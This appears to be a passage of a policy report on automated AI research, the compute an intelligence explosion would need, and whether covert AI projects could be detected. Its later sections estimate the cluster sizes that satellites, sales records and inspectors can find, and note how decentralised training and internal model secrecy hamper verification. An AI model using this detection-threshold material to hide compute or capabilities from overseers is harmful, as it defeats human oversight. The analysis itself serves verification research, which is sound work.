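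The rate at which algorithms improve also depends on how good they already are:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi} F^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, improving the algorithms by a given percentage gets harder as they get better. If *λ* is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts. Once AIs can do all the research, better algorithms also let the same chips run more AIs. Whitfill and Wu show that this leads to runaway growth on a fixed number of chips if *σ* is above 1 and *φ* + *λ* is above 1. If *σ* is below 1, runaway growth requires *φ* to be above 1. They find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have started runaway growth without AI.

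### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If computing can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought much more of it for each employee. The data contain only 27 observations, from various years between 2014 and 2024.

When Whitfill and Wu measured research computing by the number of operations, they estimated *σ* at 2.58, which implies that labour and computing can easily replace each other. But researchers who want to improve a bigger model may need bigger experiments. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run each company could do, and estimated *σ* at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ*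 of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The available data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests that experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as the final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter much if the true ratio had stayed the same, but it may have changed a lot in ten years. Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-zero estimate could therefore be badly wrong, since it effectively assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

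The truth probably lies between the two, and may depend on the kind of research. A new way to spread the same calculation over many chips needs only a short test, so careful thought can replace most of the computing. To find the right balance between model size and data, researchers had to train many models of different sizes, and careful thought could have avoided only some of that training. Even people who expect AI research to speed up dramatically expect it to still need experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company will use only 5 to 10 per cent of its computing to run its AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments.

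### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether AI's contribution to AI research is now large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which makes researchers more productive, and they then find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

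$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{research gained per point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{points gained from algorithms}} > 1$$

The return to research is 1 because algorithms and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year. The 6.5 comes from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then adds about 0.065 points. For that gain to lead to another 1 per cent improvement, each point must make research about 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

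Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9 per cent a point, which is too little. At 15 per cent a point they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the factor of four is too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

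Most of the evidence on automating AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. By Anthropic's index of research automation, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August 2026, yet the company hadn't found a sustained twofold speed-up. Outsiders can't check these numbers, and companies that sell AI have an interest in reporting impressive ones. But the pattern is what one would expect if something other than writing code, such as experiments or human judgement, limits the pace of research.

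*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model and reaches a more open conclusion. The model separates how much of the research AI can do from how much work each chip can do on those tasks, and requires both to improve quickly. The paper argues that no number of first-year computer science students could replace an outstanding researcher, and that extra copies of a weak AI may be just as poor a substitute for a better one. With the number of chips and people fixed, progress accelerated indefinitely in 49 per cent of simulations. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so its results can't be used to answer the bottleneck objection.

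If so much past progress depended on larger runs, the loop might slow further for AIs working on a fixed number of chips, making their progress slower than the historical record implies. From Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that algorithms improved about 21,000-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose runs grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But Forethought points out that this dependence on larger runs also makes the record a poorer guide, because future runs might make possible many improvements that nobody can see today.

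### Who would gain from automated research

If AIs did all the research, a team of ten might get through Byrnes's last 30 person-years of work in months. But AI researchers run on chips, so a company with 100 times as many chips can have 100 times as many researchers and 100 times as much computing for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's production function, that company does 100 times as much research whatever the elasticity *σ* is. So *σ* affects whether research explodes, but it doesn't make up for having fewer chips. Duplicated effort would narrow the gap somewhat. If *λ* is 0.5, 100 times as much research produces only 10 times as much progress.

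The actual gap is more than 100-fold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had over 1 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total is about 850 times what the $10 million project could rent for 100 days, though OpenAI also needs its chips to serve customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Automation could also remove the small team's traditional advantage of having a few exceptionally good people, because a company whose AI was as good as those people could run thousands of copies of it.

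AI agents don't work like that yet. METR tested some on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. While that remains true, a company can't get far ahead on such problems by spending a million dollars on agents, and a small team with good people can still compete.

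There are also many small teams. Suppose that discoveries come at random, in proportion to research effort, and that one company has 850 times the effort of each small team. Any particular team then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of making the next important discovery before the company does. If there are a thousand such teams, all trying different things, the chance that one of them gets there first is 54 per cent. So it would not be surprising if a small team found the decisive idea, even though any particular team is very unlikely to.

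Small teams would probably do best with methods that large companies have little reason to look for. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. A team with one unit of compute gains nothing from improving *A* beyond 1, while a rival with 70 units keeps gaining until *A* reaches 70, when its capability is 4,900 times the team's. But they suggest that algorithms may have favoured large training runs partly because the people funding research were planning them. Researchers who expected to stay small, or an AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, would look for methods that get more out of small runs.

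## Whether a large project could be hidden

A government or a large company can afford far more research than any small team, and it might want to keep that research secret. A government that secretly gathers chips has to hide them, but a well-known company can operate its data centres openly and hide only what its newest model can do.

### What reveals a large cluster

A large cluster of AI chips needs a big power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling equipment because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible this equipment makes clusters of different sizes. The last two columns of the table below assume, as before, that H100s run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

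| Cluster (H100e) | Power | Visibility from outside | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 3.5 × 10²³ | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that satellites can usually pick out | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 months |

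The satellite limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single test, in which a program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Electricity records are of limited use because many other customers also draw 10 megawatts around the clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above that size worldwide, and the United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites.

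A cluster at the edge of what satellites can find could therefore do more computing in 100 days than GPT-4's training took. This is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a limit on training. Four proposed international agreements would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A project with 10,000 H100s could reach the lowest threshold in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. The eight-chip limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest is more than a thousand times smaller than anything satellites can reliably find.

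Sales records can reveal smaller clusters, since only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million such chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A project with all of those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for the largest sites.

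A large cluster also needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might talk, and specialised parts from companies that keep their own records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. At the $45,000 per chip used earlier, those clusters would cost between $450 million and $4.5 billion. Berg and Ho imagined an American national project with 27 million H100s, which is more than all the chips in Epoch AI's count, so nobody could hide a project of that size.

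Even secret spending sometimes becomes public before anyone has built anything. *White House Approves $9 Billion Secret AI Compute Plan for Spy Agencies*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes a classified request for Nvidia chips and data centres to house them. At the price of the New Carlisle data centre, $9 billion would buy the equivalent of about 180,000 H100 chips, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 80 days. If the account is right, rivals now know roughly how much computing power US spy agencies will have, but not how the agencies will use it.

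### Chips that have already slipped through

The best evidence on how many chips can go missing comes from smuggling. The United States has banned the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but buyers there have still obtained many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

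Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that, according to prosecutors and journalists, had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It then guessed what share of all smuggling those allegations covered. If every allegation were true and together they covered 80 per cent of the smuggling, the total would be about 350,000. At 10 per cent, it would be 2.8 million. Epoch AI considered 25 per cent most likely, partly by comparison with tax evasion. After a discount for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, it got a median of 530,000.

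For the other estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each seemed to sell, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave 700,000. The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about unobserved activity. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, so discovering one more large scheme could change it considerably.

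Other estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 169,000, well within that range.

A state could do a great deal with 660,000 H100e in one place, but there is no sign that anyone has them. Reporters found dozens of sellers, many of whom sold a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. According to *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, an account of a Bloomberg investigation, Chinese companies' filings described a plan to gather many of the banned chips at a site in Xinjiang. More than a dozen people who knew about American smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market told Bloomberg they doubted that China could run a covert network large enough to supply the site. But none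 of them had heard of the plan before, so their doubts are only moderately reassuring.

### A covert state project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, considers what a government might do with hidden chips. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to register all AI chips, move them to data centres that each side can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan fails if either government can secretly build a superintelligence before then.

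The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China, if it began a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 per cent interval assumes that both governments act competently. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million before any allowance for the project being discovered, but the covert project in the version of events that the scenario describes in detail has about 500,000.

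These percentages are lower than the 3 per cent of the world's computing power that smugglers have brought into China, because they assume much stricter controls and count only what a single secret project could collect. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that inspectors would find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly from customer records and the size of large data centres. Outsiders have found a much smaller share so far, but they haven't had two governments ordering the chipmakers to cooperate.

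By the conversion used for Grok 4, 500,000 H100e could repeat that training run in

$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{8} \text{ chip-hours}}{5 \times 10^{5} \text{ chips}} \approx 700 \text{ hours}$$

or about a month. The same chips would be only 0.25 per cent of the world's supply in 2029. Alexander reports that, by the authors' calculations, a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

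One reader found this baffling. If the agreement comes into force about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, the covert project seems to have only a year of work left. The authors reply that this would be a year of work for a world with vastly more chips. About half of the 200 million H100e would be doing AI research, which is 200 times as many as the covert project has. If progress depends on research computing with the exponent *λ* from the last section, which is below 1 when parallel work overlaps, a year of the world's work takes the covert project

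$$T = 200^{\lambda} \text{ years}$$

| *λ* | Years, compared with the whole world | Years, compared with a leader that has a quarter of the world's research chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 |

(The paper uses its own, more detailed model.) The last column is probably the fairer comparison, because companies in a race don't pool their chips. A decade is therefore plausible, but so is a much shorter time if extra chips mostly repeat work others have done.

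Ideas can also leak to the covert project. The plan would require companies to publish their research, so a secret laboratory could read nearly everything the legal ones discovered. The authors accept this, but they want regulators to hold back new algorithms so that AI improves mainly because the legal projects get more chips. A covert project can copy algorithms but not chips. They also think companies will spend less on research if they have to publish what they discover.

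This defence works against gradual improvements that only help in large training runs, but much less well against the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s do 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which by Byrnes's estimate matches two million human brains. If such an algorithm exists, the covert project has far more computing power than it needs. Alexander concedes that the arrangement stops working once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university might own, because anyone could then be hiding a few suitable computers.

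In a debate with readers about a harsher plan, in which governments would destroy the factories that make advanced chips, the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project with 100,000 GPUs that kept improving its algorithms by a factor of 10 or 100 while everyone else made no progress. In a world with few other computers, such a project might be only a few years from superintelligence. One commenter thought there was over a 70 per cent chance that spies would expose it, and expected other governments to bomb it. He added that the chips would probably wear out after about five years, with no factory to replace them, and that a superintelligence might need to build robots and weapons that everyone could see. The group thought the answer wasn't obvious.

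The paper's forecast for a later date, 2040, is more confident. It predicts that by then reliable lie detectors and better ways to monitor data centres will have shown that no covert project exists. Neither government can count on those tools yet.

### Training across many sites

A project doesn't need all its chips in one building. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then exchange and combine their changes, which takes far less communication than keeping every chip constantly in sync. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the growing success of this method as a difficulty for inspectors looking for undeclared clusters.

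Runs over the ordinary internet are still small by frontier standards. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this kind, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

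$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is more than GPT-3's training compute, but a thousandth of Grok 4's. At $2 an hour, the same compute would cost about $660,000, so a small project could afford the chips without volunteers. These public runs are a poor guide to what a government could do. A government would own all the machines and could pay for much faster connections between them, though each extra site would need staff, power and suppliers.

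### Secrets inside a company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe how an intelligence explosion could happen inside a well-known company without outsiders noticing. The company gives its best model to its own researchers first. The model helps them build a better one, which the company also keeps for internal use, and the cycle repeats. Outsiders still judge the company by its public product, which is several steps behind its internal models.

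Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would leave a very small group to decide whether the AI was safe and what to do with it. He worried as much about the power this group would have as about losing control of the AI.

How far ahead a company could get depends on how long it keeps the secret and how fast its research is moving. On the earlier estimates, frontier progress is worth a 30-fold increase in training compute each year. If a company holds its best model back for three months, that model is ahead of the public frontier by the equivalent of

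$$30^{3/12} \approx 2.3$$

times as much compute. If automated research made progress three times faster, the same three months would be worth a factor of 13. At ten times the speed, they would be worth nearly 5,000. A delay that hardly matters today could then conceal most of the way to superintelligence.

A company's spending might not reveal a hidden project, because running a large workforce of AIs as researchers would use only a small part of its computing budget. Staff are more likely to expose the project, since it is hard to keep hundreds of people quiet for long. But if AIs did most of the work, fewer people would need to know.

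Companies kept capable models to themselves in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring but didn't offer it for general use. Much of the interest in the model was in its ability to find security flaws. Lohn (2026, *Andrew Lohn Testimony*) told a US commission on relations with China that the Chinese government would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. He added that the companies are now even more attractive targets because they hold a backlog of thousands of undisclosed flaws in other people's software. OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve long-standing mathematical problems a month before it released the model. It later published test results from an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2.

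None of these models stayed completely secret. OpenAI revealed its own, but Mythos became public by accident in late March, before Anthropic announced it, when Fortune reported on draft material that the company had left in an unsecured data store. Outsiders might not have heard of a model that a company guarded more carefully and didn't mention. So these examples show that a company can hold back a model more advanced than its public ones for at least weeks, but they don't show how long the longest such secret has lasted.

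Foreign governments may know more about a hidden project than the public does. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that spies could steal or monitor closely guarded models in today's leading data centres, and probably also in the most advanced ones under construction. If so, a company may find it easier to hide a breakthrough from customers, small competitors and perhaps its own government than from a determined foreign intelligence service.

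Companies used to publish much more about how they trained their models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that employees press their companies to do so again, so that outside experts can follow what is happening. The American think tank IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. This would help most against a hidden cluster, but would do little to reveal what a known company had achieved on chips everyone already knew about.

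### Whether rivals could see enough to deter one another

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a theory of deterrence that assumes states can watch one another's progress. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, with covert cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centres if necessary. Since each side knows this, neither should try to gain sole control. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

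Deterrence of this kind requires a state to notice a dangerous project in time to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think espionage can provide much of the warning, and that data centres are easy targets because they are large and fragile. Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that reliable observation is much harder than they allow. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can make a project more dangerous without adding chips or data centres. Research spread over many places is harder to track. More aggressive spying can also make a crisis more likely.

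Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed projects. Suppose that two of every 100 large AI projects are real attempts at sole control of superintelligence. Spies correctly identify 90 per cent of those, and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that an accused project is guilty is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.9 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 98} \approx 27\%$$

With these invented but fairly generous numbers, nearly three out of four acts of sabotage would hit a harmless project. A government that waited for stronger evidence would make fewer such mistakes but would be more likely to act too late.

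Deterrence doesn't require certainty, however. A state might hold back if it saw even a moderate chance of losing its data centres, and a rival could respond to weak evidence with more spying or a minor cyberattack before considering a missile strike. This makes MAIM fairly plausible against a covert cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, which would take a year or more to assemble and give spies many chances to find it. MAIM is less convincing against a sudden advance inside a company whose data centres looked the same the day before. It would hardly work against a $10 million project in a rented corner of a commercial data centre, since neither government would know which building to watch.
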